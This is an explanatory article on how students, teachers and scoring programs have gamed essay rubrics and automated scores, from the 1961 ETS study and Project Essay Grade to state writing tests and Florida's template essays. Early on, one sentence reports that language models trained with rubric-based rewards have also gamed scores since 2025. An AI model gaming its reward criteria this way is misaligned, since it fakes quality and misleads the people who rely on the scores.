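# Gaming of analytic scoring rubrics in education and automated essay scoring

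## Scoring writing by criteria and by proxy, 1961 to 1983

A scoring rubric lists the qualities a marker should look for in a piece of work and the marks each can earn. Schools and examination boards use rubrics for essays because a judgment of quality made without one varies from reader to reader and gives the student little to act on. In automated essay scoring, which researchers have worked on since the 1960s, computer programs mark essays by counting features of the text, such as commas and long words. Both methods replace something hard to observe with something easier to observe. Testing specialists call the quality a test is supposed to measure, such as the ability to write a sound argument, the construct. A proxy is something easier to observe that tends to accompany the construct, such as an essay's length or its share of rare words.

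Gaming here means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. It does not require an intent to deceive. A student who writes five paragraphs with no particular idea in them, because a conscientious teacher said that markers like five paragraphs, is gaming the score just as much as one who memorises an essay the night before. Students, teachers and test-preparation companies have all gamed scores, and since 2025 so have language models trained with rewards for meeting rubric criteria.

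Two American studies from the 1960s supplied most of the ideas and much of the vocabulary. Research at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind many American admissions tests, produced a set of criteria, and research at the University of Connecticut produced a computer program.

### Fifty-three readers and five factors

ETS had some reason to doubt that essays were worth marking. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, compared essay questions with multiple-choice questions and paragraph-revision exercises, and could not show that any of them measured a factor other than general verbal ability. If that was right, essays cost more to mark than multiple-choice tests but gave no additional information. Multiple-choice tests were also getting cheaper, as IBM had released a machine for scoring them in 1938. According to Blood's *Automated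 Essay Scoring*, ETS continued to measure the writing of foreign students with multiple-choice questions until 1986.

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined how readers differed in judging essays. Fifty-three distinguished readers from six fields sorted 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability into nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The study deliberately gave them no common standard, to see what differences of opinion prevail when nobody controls the grading.

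The readers' grades differed widely. Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades from one reader or another, and no paper received fewer than five. People remember these figures, but they partly reflect the size of the panel, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who gives an odd grade. The median correlation between pairs of readers, .31, is a better measure. A correlation of 1 means that two readers' grades rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that one reader's grades don't help predict the other's. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two readers have in common, which was a little under 10% for a typical pair here.

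In the language of testing, this was a failure of reliability. Reliability is the extent to which scorers agree, with one another or with themselves on a second reading. One remedy is to average several readers, since their private quirks partly cancel. If single readers correlate at $r$, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) puts the reliability of the average of $k$ readers at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

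With a correlation of $r = .31$ between readers, the reliability of their combined score is about .47 for two readers, .64 for four and .78 for eight. Any examination board would be reluctant to have every paper read eight times.

The other remedy is to get readers to look for the same things, which first required finding out what they were looking for. Diederich and colleagues applied factor analysis, a statistical method, to a table of correlations between readers' grades to find groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to single readers. The rest reflected a substantial core of agreement on general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. The readers' comments on the papers helped to show what each school cared about. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*,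 gives the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour.

Diederich later turned these factors into a marking scale, which he published in 1966. The marker gave each of eight criteria a mark from one to five, multiplied each mark by a weight, and added up the results. This is an analytic rubric, which gives separate marks for separate criteria and combines them by a rule. The alternative is holistic scoring, in which the reader gives one mark for the overall impression of the piece. The table shows two essays marked on a smaller analytic rubric invented for illustration.

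| Criterion (marked 1 to 5) | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Organisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wording | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flavour | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanics | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted total (out of 40) | | 27 | 27 |

Essay A has substantial ideas but is untidily written, while Essay B is neat but nearly empty. They get the same total because adding the criterion scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A holistic reader might prefer either essay but would have to choose. The weights also show students how many marks each improvement would earn. Ideas carry the most marks here, but a student with a week to prepare may find it much easier to go from two to five on mechanics than from two to three on ideas, and either improvement adds three marks.

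Studies of whether markers agree reveal none of this, because they measure reliability rather than validity, the extent to which a score tracks the construct. Two readers who both marked essays by the handwriting could agree perfectly, and their marks would be reliable but nearly worthless. A very unreliable mark, however, can't track anything closely. In the usual theory, a mark's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which for a single reader in the 1961 study is about .56. It was therefore reasonable to work on reliability first. The danger was in treating agreement as proof that the marks were right, an assumption that Blood says is common in language testing. One of the studies Blood reviews, by Shi in 2001, found that native and non-native English speakers gave similar holistic scores to essays by students at a Chinese university but justified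 them quite differently. The native speakers cited content and language, while the others cited organisation and length. Shi suggested using an analytic rubric to make readers attend to the whole construct.

Writing specialists have argued over the 1961 study ever since. Bob Broad charged in 2003 that it was designed to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing, and several others, once including Haswell, have treated it as the origin of every rubric that narrows what students may write. Haswell later took a more favourable view, that Diederich offered the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers sort out their disagreements and did not want to put a single score on a paper. Diederich thought little of marks, and once wrote "to hell with it" about the whole system of course marks.

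Haswell's defence of Diederich seems right about what he intended, but researchers used the scale to produce scores for more than two decades. Good intentions also don't justify turning the five factors into criteria. The factors described how readers differed, with some caring mostly about ideas and others mostly about mechanics. Once they became criteria, every reader had to mark all five and every writer had to satisfy them all.

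### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, an educational researcher at the University of Connecticut, began work on Project Essay Grade (PEG) in December 1964, with money first from the College Entrance Examination Board and then from the United States Office of Education. According to Blood, Page hoped that a machine would reduce teachers' marking and so encourage them to assign more writing.

Page coined two terms to distinguish what a reader values from what a computer can count. A "trin" is an intrinsic variable that matters to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is something the computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it. Page's 1966 article, quoted at length in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), uses diction as its example. A computer of the time could not tell whether a word was apt. But students with better diction probably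 use less common words, and a computer could calculate the proportion of words in an essay that were missing from a list of common ones. Perelman, a former director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of machine scoring, equates trin and prox with construct and proxy, which remain the more common terms.

The method is set out by Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a conference paper with results up to the middle of 1967. The team collected 272 essays by high-school students in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers, working independently, judged the overall quality of each. Clerical workers typed the essays onto punched cards. A program running on an IBM 7040 then counted thirty proxes in every essay, and a multiple regression found the set of weights that brought the weighted sum of the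 counts as close as possible to the teachers' marks:

$$\text{predicted mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}.$$

Each $x$ is a count or a simple transformation of one, and each $b$ is its weight. As Blood points out, Page accepted any feature that helped to predict the mark, whether or not it looked sensible to a theorist of writing. Nobody chose the weights for their educational merit either. A selection of the thirty proxes follows. The weights are standardised, so a weight of .32 means that an essay one standard deviation above average on that prox gets a predicted mark .32 standard deviations higher, other things equal.

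| Prox | Correlation with teachers' marks | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Number of commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Connective words | .18 | −.02 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |

The two columns differ because the proxes overlap. Essays with many common words also have many short words, so the list of common words adds little once word length is in the equation. Essay length overlaps less with the other proxes and keeps its full weight, the largest of the thirty.

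The weighted sum correlated .71 with the teachers' marks and accounted for about half of the variation in them. By May 1967 a revised version had reached .77, or about 59%. A formula with thirty adjustable weights will always fit the essays it was built on too closely, so Page also derived the weights from one group of essays and tested them on 138 essays by other students. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", Page printed the correlations among five judges of those essays, four teachers and the computer. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and a reader could not tell from them which judge was the computer.

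If teachers' marks correlate at a little over .5 with one another, the theory behind the Spearman–Brown formula implies that one teacher's marks should correlate at roughly .65 with the average of four colleagues' marks. Page's first program reached .71, which is slightly higher, though some of the difference is overfitting. The program was therefore about as good as one more teacher at predicting a panel's average mark. Page thought the 1967 version was better than one teacher.

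Critics had said that a machine might be able to score mechanics but would fail on originality. Page's next experiment, in 1966, combined the two methods. He brought together 32 Connecticut English teachers to mark 256 essays on five traits adapted partly from Diederich, with eight teachers marking each essay. He then used the same thirty counts to predict the teachers' scores on each trait. After corrections for overfitting and for the teachers' unreliability, the correlations were .78 for ideas, .64 for organisation, .77 for style, .69 for mechanics and .78 for creativity.

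The program did better on creativity than on mechanics. Page took this as an answer to the critics and attributed the remaining difficulty to the human judges, who agreed less about creativity than about any other trait. A less flattering explanation is that students who write creatively also tend, in an ordinary classroom, to use longer and more varied words. None of the program's thirty counts, which include commas, dashes and word lengths, measures creativity itself. Teachers who like an essay may also mark it up on every trait, although Page did find that the traits varied separately to some degree. The correlation is real, but creativity and the features the program counts can occur together in a population of writers without either causing the other.

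Page acknowledged that essay grading needed only a fraction of the information in a text and that the programs had "largely ignored order and sequence". A student who shuffled the words within every sentence would have kept nearly all of the counts, and so nearly all of the mark. Page planned a grader that would parse sentences, work out what pronouns referred to and compare an essay's content with a model answer, but four of its most important parts depended on unsolved problems in linguistics. In the meantime, the project was shelved. "The world was not yet ready for it," Page told Education Week (1995), explaining that there were no personal computers and students wrote by hand. Commercial engines that arrived in the 1990s, such as ETS's e-rater, still relied on weighted counts fitted to human marks.

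### What happens when writers aim at the proxy

The students who wrote Page's 272 essays had no reason to think anyone would count their commas, and all of the correlations above depend on that. Perelman compares a proxy to the shelves in a private library. A visitor who sees three walls of books can reasonably guess that the owner is well read, but the owner may have bought them for show, as interior decorators do when they buy books by the foot.

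In an invented example of how this affects a scoring formula, six students write essays. A careful panel rates each essay's quality out of ten, and a program counts its uncommon words per hundred.

| Student | Quality | Uncommon words, before | Predicted mark, before | Uncommon words, after | Predicted mark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 4.1 | 9 | 6.7 |
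| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Dev | 5 | 8 | 5.8 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Eve | 6 | 7 | 4.9 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Finn | 7 | 9 | 6.7 | 10 | 7.6 |

Before anyone knows about the program, the correlation between quality and uncommon words is .89. Regression gives the formula mark = 0.886 × (uncommon words per hundred) − 1.26. The formula makes mistakes, such as marking Eve below Dev, but it mostly puts the students in the right order, and its average mark is 4.5, the same as the panel's.

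Then a list of impressive, uncommon words circulates among the students. Everyone learns some of it, and the weaker students, who have more to gain, mostly learn more. Suppose the essays are otherwise exactly as good as before. The formula is unchanged and the program's arithmetic is correct, but the average predicted mark rises from 4.5 to 7.6 while the average quality stays at 4.5. The correlation between quality and the use of uncommon words falls to zero, and Ana, the weakest writer, now ties with Finn, the strongest.

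Those are two separate kinds of damage, and they need not come together. Had every student added exactly five uncommon words per hundred, all the marks would have risen by the same amount, the order would have survived and the correlation would still be .89. In general, let the proxy in ordinary writing be $P = aQ + e$, where $Q$ is quality and $e$ is unrelated noise, and let each writer add an amount $G$ by gaming. Then

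$$\operatorname{cov}(P+G,\,Q) = a\operatorname{var}(Q) + \operatorname{cov}(G,\,Q).$$

If $G$ is the same for everyone, only the average changes. If it varies from writer to writer without regard to quality, it adds noise and weakens the correlation. If weaker writers game more, the second term is negative and can cancel the first, as it does in the table. Better writers may also game more, perhaps because they can afford the coaching, in which case the proxy can keep correlating with quality while the marks mean less and less. So a continued correlation between scores and quality doesn't show that nobody is gaming the scores.

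Two statements from the 1970s describe the general problem, though neither comes from the study of writing. One is by the economist Charles Goodhart, who said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was drawing on the British monetary authorities' experience with a new way of managing the money supply, adopted in 1971, which Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls "troublesome and at times unhappy". He meant the law as a humorous aside, according to the recollection reprinted in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), but he based it on something he had observed. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973 and 1974 could have upset any economic relationship, yet the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the relationships that the authorities had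 chosen as targets.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s from evaluating social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law covers only the first of these harms, the loss of information. In the example of the six students, the second harm would be the hours Ana spent on the word list when she might have been learning to write.

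Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal but took it seriously, and some of it came from schools. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on the children's gains in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied, correctly, that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lost their value and distorted teaching when scores became its goal. Many commentators, including Campbell, thought that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though Campbell noted that an earlier writer on performance measures had doubted it. PEG's thirty proxes and Diederich's eight criteria both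 combine several indicators. In PEG's case, at least, this gives little protection, because two of the proxes, length and variation in word length, carried by far the largest weights.

### The Brooklyn College essays

An early report of students doing something like this in a writing test comes from the City University of New York, which used an essay to place incoming students. Kenneth Bruffee described it in 1983 in a newsletter on writing assessment that the university ran with federal support. WAC Clearinghouse's *Notes from the National Testing Network in Writing* (2003) contains the newsletter's full run. During one testing period, readers at Brooklyn College found a whole batch of papers whose writers had tried to make their essays coherent by using the same connecting words, "however", "accordingly" and "therefore", in the same order in paragraph after paragraph.

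The choice of target made sense. *Perceptions of Writing Skills* reports an ETS study from about the same time, in which readers went through essays from a College Board composition test of December 1979 a second time and rated each on twenty characteristics. Transition, organisation, supporting evidence and originality of ideas were among those that most influenced the original holistic marks, while syntax and vocabulary mattered less. Connecting words are the part of a transition that a student can memorise. In ordinary prose "therefore" tends to appear where one thing follows from another, but a student can also use it where nothing does.

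Bruffee's report is an anecdote about one batch at one college. It is good evidence that students had learned a formula, presumably from the same teacher or the same coaching, but it doesn't show that the formula worked, since the readers recognized it. Perelman, who revived the story in 2020, argues that a scoring program would have missed the trick and rewarded it. This is nearly right for PEG, the one program whose weights Page had published by then. PEG gave connective words a weight of −.02, so the connectives as such would have earned the Brooklyn students nothing. But it gave positive weights to longer words, more varied word lengths, extra commas and extra length. "Accordingly" has eleven letters and "therefore" nine, and writers usually put a comma after each. PEG also took almost no account of order, so it had no variable that would have detected the same three words repeated in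 the same sequence in every paragraph.

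## American state writing tests and teaching to the rubric, 1990 to 2010

The formula in the Brooklyn College essays probably came from one teacher or one coaching class. During the 1990s, state education departments gave teachers across America a reason to look for a similar formula, and then published most of the information they needed to find one.

State education departments meant their writing tests to improve teaching. Viadero (2000), in *Technical Difficulties*, places the new essay tests within a movement that began in the 1970s, when educators and researchers who distrusted multiple-choice questions wanted students to show what they could do. Supporters reasoned that if teachers were going to teach to the test anyway, the test might as well be a piece of writing. A 1990 Florida law required writing tests in grades 4, 8 and 10, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Assessment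 Archive*. By 2000, 35 states asked students for actual writing samples. George Hillocks, a University of Chicago English professor who had studied these tests for several years, soon counted 48 states with some form of writing assessment.

### From scoring guide to lesson plan

ASCD, an association for teachers and school administrators, described the usual scoring procedure in the mid-2000s. The test's developers write a guide to what an essay at each score should look like, pick sample papers to illustrate each score, and train readers on the samples until the readers agree. Two readers then score each essay separately, and a third usually scores it too if their scores are more than a point apart. Readers score holistically and fairly quickly, but with a list of criteria in mind, so each mark is based on something like an analytic rubric. Pennsylvania's list, which was typical, had five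 criteria (focus, content, organisation, style, and conventions such as spelling and grammar), each with four levels from Below Basic to Advanced.

Commercial scoring companies claimed to need about a minute per essay. At that speed, a tidy opening helps the score considerably. Gardiner (2004) altered essays from a statewide writing test so that the number of errors changed partway through, and found that raters rarely revised their impression from the first half.

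States also published their scoring materials. The Florida Department of Education's *FCAT & FCAT 2.0 Writing* shows that the state released its past questions, rubrics and scoring guides, along with the sample papers it used to train scorers. Marked essays with official comments are a very good guide to what to teach, and teachers used them that way. Daniel Ferri, who taught sixth grade in Illinois, told Viadero that students in the district learned to write a standard number of paragraphs and to use approved transition words, because these were on the scorers' checklists.

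Low scores could prompt schools to teach to the test. In spring 2001 California replaced a multiple-choice writing test with essays, and nearly all the usually high-achieving students at one San Diego elementary school fell short of proficiency. Manzo (2001) reported in *Schools Stress Writing for the Test* that the district quickly began gathering lesson plans to match what officials expected on later tests. A reading specialist at the school thought teachers would probably teach the three tested genres "pretty well", but that the purpose of writing would shift from communicating to passing the test.

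The tests' unreliability gave teachers another reason to want a formula, since a student writing a single essay on an unknown topic would want a plan that worked for any topic. H. D. Hoover, who helped write the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, put the reliability of a single writing task at .35 or .4, where reliability now means agreement between a student's scores on different days with different questions. Hoover told Viadero that if 100 students whose essays put them in the top quarter wrote on a new question in the same genre the next day, only 43 would be in the top quarter again and 10 would be in the bottom one. The Spearman–Brown formula, with tasks in place of readers and a starting reliability of .4, gives .80 for six tasks and .87 for ten. This fits the advice of Richard Shavelson, then dean of education at Stanford, that a sound measure needs between six and ten tasks, but many states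 used far fewer.

### Why five paragraphs score safely

The best-known plan is the five-paragraph essay. Its first paragraph introduces the topic, the next three each develop one point, and the last sums up. Some teachers planned it down to the sentence. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* (2004) describes a teacher who felt obliged by the state test to prescribe a three-sentence introduction that restated the question in the first or second sentence and listed all three points in the third. Each body paragraph had a topic sentence followed by four or five more sentences. One of these had to be compound, and the last had to refer back to the thesis. The conclusion restated the thesis and the question.

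Here is an invented body paragraph on that plan, arguing that the school year should be longer:

> First of all, a longer school year would help students learn more. Learning is important because people who learn more are more successful in life. My cousin works hard at school, for example, and it has helped my cousin in many ways. If all students learned more, they would all be more successful. This is one reason why our school year should be longer.

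The paragraph gives no reason to think that a longer school year would teach anyone anything, and "lunch break" could replace "school year" without any other changes. Yet someone reading it quickly with Pennsylvania's five criteria in mind would find something to credit under each.

| Criterion | What the plan supplies | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | A thesis in the introduction, repeated in every paragraph | An answer to the difficult part of the question |
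| Content | Three reasons, each with an explanation and an example | Any connection between the example and the reason |
| Organisation | An introduction, a conclusion and a transition at each join | A reason for the points to come in that order |
| Style | A compound sentence in each paragraph | Words chosen for this subject |
| Conventions | Short, familiar sentences that the student has practised | Practice with sentences that a harder thought would need |

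The need for content should make a rubric harder to game, since a careful reader could mark down a paragraph that has none. The Texas Education Agency's 1993 scoring guide shows most clearly what states accepted as content. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) criticizes the guide line by line. Students had to write about whether all teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. Texas teachers told Hillocks's team that elaboration mattered most for passing, and the guide included a model of a "fully elaborated" reason.

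Hillocks analysed the model using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim needs evidence and often a warrant, a general rule explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The model paragraph makes five supporting claims: students will forget what they learned, their college grades will suffer, some of them work to pay for necessities, paying off a first loan builds good credit, and some have to help their parents with bills. The only evidence is that the writer pays $350 a month in car and insurance payments for a Nissan 280 ZX, which may not be a necessity. A top-scoring essay on the same question, which the state's commentary praised for its "convincing evidence", contradicted itself. The writer argued that the three months between school and college were too short for anyone to forget much, and then argued from personal experience that it is easy to forget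 things over a three-month summer.

This example comes from one guide to one question, though Hillocks says that Illinois and many other states would have supplied similar ones. The standard is also demanding for teenagers whose exam paper contained no facts about community service. Test developers left facts out on purpose because they tried to avoid giving any student an advantage from special knowledge. Directors of state assessments told Hillocks that they could not hold students responsible for content. This was a reasonable way to be fair, but it left readers with little to mark except the form of an argument. The state may therefore not have considered an essay with empty reasons to be gaming. Such an essay is gaming only if the test was supposed to measure reasoning, as the standards in several of these states implied.

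Length is also an easy proxy for elaboration. One Texas supervisor admitted walking around the room during the exam and urging students to write more, which was against the law, without asking that the additions be better. Hillocks cites 1982 research by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia in which students who were asked to continue added another passage about as long as the last.

### The "vacuous" finding

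Critics of rubrics often cite *Writing to the Rubric* (Mabry, 1999), an article in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan*. Mabry argued that standardised scoring makes marks more reliable and schools easier to compare, but that "standardized writing is not good writing", because good writing needs individual expression. Mabry also wrote that rubrics become "arbiters of quality and agents of control". Rubrics could plausibly influence teaching this way because scorers agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about ideas. Test designers who want agreement will therefore favour spelling and organisation, and teachers will then do the same.

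The claim people remember from Mabry's article, as Kohn reports it in *The Trouble with Rubrics* (2006), comes from research in which students who complied with the rubric tended to score higher but produced "vacuous" writing. If independent judges rated the essays without seeing the rubric scores, the research would be direct evidence that poor writing can score well on a rubric. But Kohn cites only Mabry's article and does not identify the study, its sample or who judged the writing vacuous. ASCD's 2004 article counts Mabry as part of a "solid core of evidence" and gives no more detail. The original study has not been traced, so the claim is best treated as a secondhand report of the finding, not as a measurement of how often this happens.

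*A Mania for Rubrics* (Newkirk, 2000), an essay by an English professor at the University of New Hampshire, recounts a report in a magazine for educators about a kindergarten class preparing for a drawing test. The teacher showed the children a drawing that would earn the top score of 4, and pointed out the green and brown ground, the tree, the sky, the clouds and the sun. She then showed them a 3, in which some of these were less clear. The children drew their own pictures, rated a partner's, and spent the rest of the lesson improving their work until every picture had reached level 4 or gone up at least one level. The magazine presented the lesson as a success, which it was by the rubric's standard, but Newkirk called it "capitulation". The children seem to have learned little about drawing beyond what the scorer wanted.

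Newkirk also admitted to cheating on rubrics with fixed weights by forming an overall impression of an essay first and then adjusting the category marks until they added up to it. This protects a teacher from overrating neat, empty work, but testing companies trained their readers to follow the rubric as written. Whether rubrics do more good in ordinary classrooms, where the marker knows the student and nobody is ranking schools, is a separate question.

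### Five states compared

Hillocks's study is the most substantial evidence that the form of a test changes what teachers teach. He published it as a book, *The Testing Trap* (2002), and in shorter form in the 2003 article. He chose five states whose writing tests differed in format, procedures and consequences. His team interviewed more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators in six districts of each state and the state officials in charge of the tests, and collected teaching materials and official documents.

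| State | What students wrote | Information supplied | Interviewees describing formulaic teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Response to a set question in 40 minutes | None | 72% |
| Texas | Response to a set question in up to a school day | None | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | Portfolio of several pieces over a year or more | Students chose their own topics | 6% |
| New York (grade 11) | Four essays | Texts for three of the four | 5% |

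The fifth state, Oregon, set questions similar to those in Texas and Illinois, but the article gives no percentage for it. "Formulaic" mostly means the five-paragraph essay. In one district where it had become policy, an elementary school principal described plans to prepare kindergartners for it by teaching them to say they had three reasons for things. A third-grade teacher there used "first, next, last" to make sure students wrote three body paragraphs, and told Hillocks, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" Nobody the team interviewed there mentioned teaching students how to develop the substance of an argument.

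Formulaic teaching was more common in Illinois than in Texas, although Hillocks describes the stakes for schools as low in Illinois and high in Texas. Time pressure doesn't explain the pattern very well either, because Texas students had nearly a full school day and more than half of the interviewees there still described a formula. The material students had to work with is a better explanation. In Texas and Illinois, they had to argue about an unfamiliar policy with no facts to hand, and a ready-made plan is most useful to a writer with little to say. New York gave students texts to write about and required evidence.

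Kentucky's portfolios made formulas unattractive for other reasons too. Students chose their topics, had months to revise, and had to include several kinds of writing, some from subjects other than English. No single formula suits both a short story and a report on a science project, and a student with a year to find something to say doesn't need a formula for starting with no ideas.

The percentages deserve some caution. In his *Book Review* for the language-testing newsletter Shiken (2006), Tim Newfields complains that the book reports percentages of Texas teachers without giving the number of interviews or explaining how Hillocks collected the data. The article gives a total of 350, or about 70 people per state if spread evenly. In a simple random sample of that size, the difference between 55% and 6% would be far too large to be chance. But people in the same district share training and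 policies, so each state effectively provides closer to six independent observations than seventy. The five states also differ in many ways besides their tests. And the interviews record what teachers told a well-known critic of the tests, which may not be quite what they did in class.

Avoiding the five-paragraph essay did not guarantee good writing either. According to Newfields's summary of the book, Hillocks thought that what New York accepted as analysis often just repeated facts from the supplied texts, and that Kentucky's sample papers often fell short of the state's own criteria.

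Unlike with timed tests, schools scored their own students' portfolios, and those scores counted towards the state's evaluation of the school. FairTest's *Kentucky Portfolio Scoring Improves* describes an independent rescoring of 6,592 portfolios from 100 schools. At schools chosen at random, the new marks led the state to lower the school's score by an average of 5.09 points on a 140-point scale. At schools chosen because their results looked odd, the average reduction was 10.87 points. A similar audit of 1992–93 had cut scores by more than 35 points, a quarter of the scale. Some of the overscoring surely came from teachers still learning to apply a new standard, which would explain why it shrank so much in a few years. Still, the portfolio removed most of the reward for formulaic essays but gave schools a reason to mark generously, and only outside readers could correct the inflated scores.

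Hillocks wanted timed tests to give students evidence to use, as New York's did, and tried the idea at Maine West High School near Chicago. Ninth-graders spent five or six weeks on argument. Before and after the unit, they wrote about a proposed security policy, using tables of crime statistics and pages of testimony. Raters who did not know which essays came first scored the later ones more than 1.2 standard deviations higher, a very large gain for a school program. Hillocks had advised the program and written the scoring guide, which gave credit for evidence, warrants and rebuttals, all of which the unit taught. So this was also teaching to the rubric. It was probably a better rubric to teach to, since students who must use figures from a table have to read the table. But the study had no comparison group and no test scored on another basis, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how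 much better the students had become at arguing.

### Template essays in Florida

In July 2009 Florida's Department of Education wrote to 12 school districts about "template writing" at 49 of their schools. Education Week reported that scorers had found the same memorised phrases in essay after essay. Common phrases in the fourth-grade essays included "a kaleidoscope of colors encircled me", "one quintessential, supersonic day" and the scene change "Poof! Now I'm in dragon land". An Associated Press story reprinted in *Teaching to the Test* (phouka, 2009) also includes "I ran as fast as wildfire". The department complained that memorising such phrases distorts the writing process and turns the test into something like a fill-in-the-blanks exercise.

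These phrases are general enough to fit almost any story, and a teacher might supply them after noticing that markers give credit for vivid language as well as five-paragraph structure. A marker who read only one essay about being encircled by a kaleidoscope might take the phrase for the work of an unusually lively nine-year-old. The department could catch templates because its scorers read many essays from the same school and could see a phrase repeated across a class. They would have missed a template that only one student had bought or invented.

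The year before, the department had flagged only four schools. Education Week suggested that the increase might have come from the department telling scorers to look for certain phrases, in which case template writing may have been common for years. Teachers at dozens of schools apparently thought the phrases would help, but the published reports don't give the essays' marks, so they don't show that the phrases worked.

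Teachers had reason to care about the scores because the Florida test counted towards federal judgments of whether schools were making adequate progress, as the US Department of Education's inspector general's office noted in an audit of the test's scoring in 2007–08. The state's response to the templates was mild. Victoria Ash, who ran the state's school assessment office, told districts that the state education department was beginning to discuss "appropriate consequences". The department decided that memorising phrases was not technically cheating and scored the essays on their merits. That was fair to the children, who had only done what their teachers asked, but it also meant that the essays kept any points the phrases had earned.

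Two years later Florida tightened its scoring. *Anatomy of FCAT Failure* (Sunshine State News, 2012) describes a July 2011 memo warning districts of stricter marking for spelling, punctuation, grammar and the overall construction of essays. Results fell steeply in 2012, and the State Board of Education then lowered the standard (*2012 FCAT Writing Scores Fall Dramatically; State BOE Lowers Standards*, 2012). Florida's students had presumably not become much worse at writing in a year, so their earlier scores had depended heavily on how lenient the markers were.

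### What a formula can do for weak writers

Officials who defended the tests were concerned with students who could not yet write an organised page. Robert Anderson, of California's education department, told Manzo that schools had to some degree neglected low-performing students, and that the test now made clear to teachers that "D and F students have got to achieve". Even Lucy Calkins of Teachers College, Columbia University, a prominent critic of test preparation, agreed that many teachers had not taught writing at all before it was tested.

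The five-paragraph plan is a real improvement for a student who used to write half a page of disconnected sentences. The student now takes a position, keeps to one point at a time and finishes the essay. Organisation is part of writing well, and readers in the ETS study of College Board essays gave it considerable weight. If a student's organisation improves, part of the higher score is earned rather than gamed.

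The defence is weaker as an argument for teaching the plan to everyone, or for years. Sally Hampton of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching thought that the new tests had led many teachers to introduce a wider variety of writing, but that in the worst classrooms students practised only the types on the test, often by rote. Calkins and Stephen Tchudi, a professor of English in Nevada, went further and said that broad teaching produces both the highest test scores and the best writing. If they are right, drilling the formula is not even an efficient way to game the test. Manzo reports that research supports them but names no study, and a school whose students already write well may find it easier to teach broadly. A more likely attraction of the formula is that teachers can use it without much training, while the broader approach takes a lot of class time and can intimidate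 teachers who have rarely taught writing. None of the people quoted had compared weak writers who learned the formula with similar students who didn't, or checked whether the first group ever moved beyond it.

### Checking gains against a second test

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher who worked at RAND and Boston College, is closely associated with a way to find out how much of a gain is real. When scores rise on the test that schools are preparing for, the researcher looks at a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. Better readers should do better on both. Tricks that fit the first test should help little on the second. If $L$ is the average improvement in learning and $I$ is the part of the gain peculiar to the first test, then

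$$\Delta_{\text{state}} = L + I, \qquad \Delta_{\text{audit}} = L, \qquad I = \Delta_{\text{state}} - \Delta_{\text{audit}}.$$

If average scores rise by half a standard deviation on the state test but by only a tenth on the audit test, four-fifths of the state test gain is inflation. This comparison can detect gaming that raises every student's score equally, which does not show up in correlations. It assumes that the two tests cover the same skills, that comparable students take both, and that students try about equally hard on each.

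Researchers usually check gains on state tests against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for schools. Koretz's standard example, described in Education Week, is fourth-grade reading in Kentucky, where scores on the state's test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 while NAEP scores fell slightly. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". Hillocks admired Kentucky's writing portfolios, but this example concerns reading.

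*Source of Lake Wobegon*, named for the tendency of American states to report that their students were above average, disputes this explanation and calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant". The leading piece of that evidence is an experiment in an unidentified school district with unidentified tests. The article also argues that researchers in this tradition ignored deliberate cheating by educators. Cheating and coaching would both produce a gap between the two tests, so comparing them can show that a gain is inflated but not how. Researchers still use the comparison, as in *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which examines how trends on state tests and NAEP diverge.

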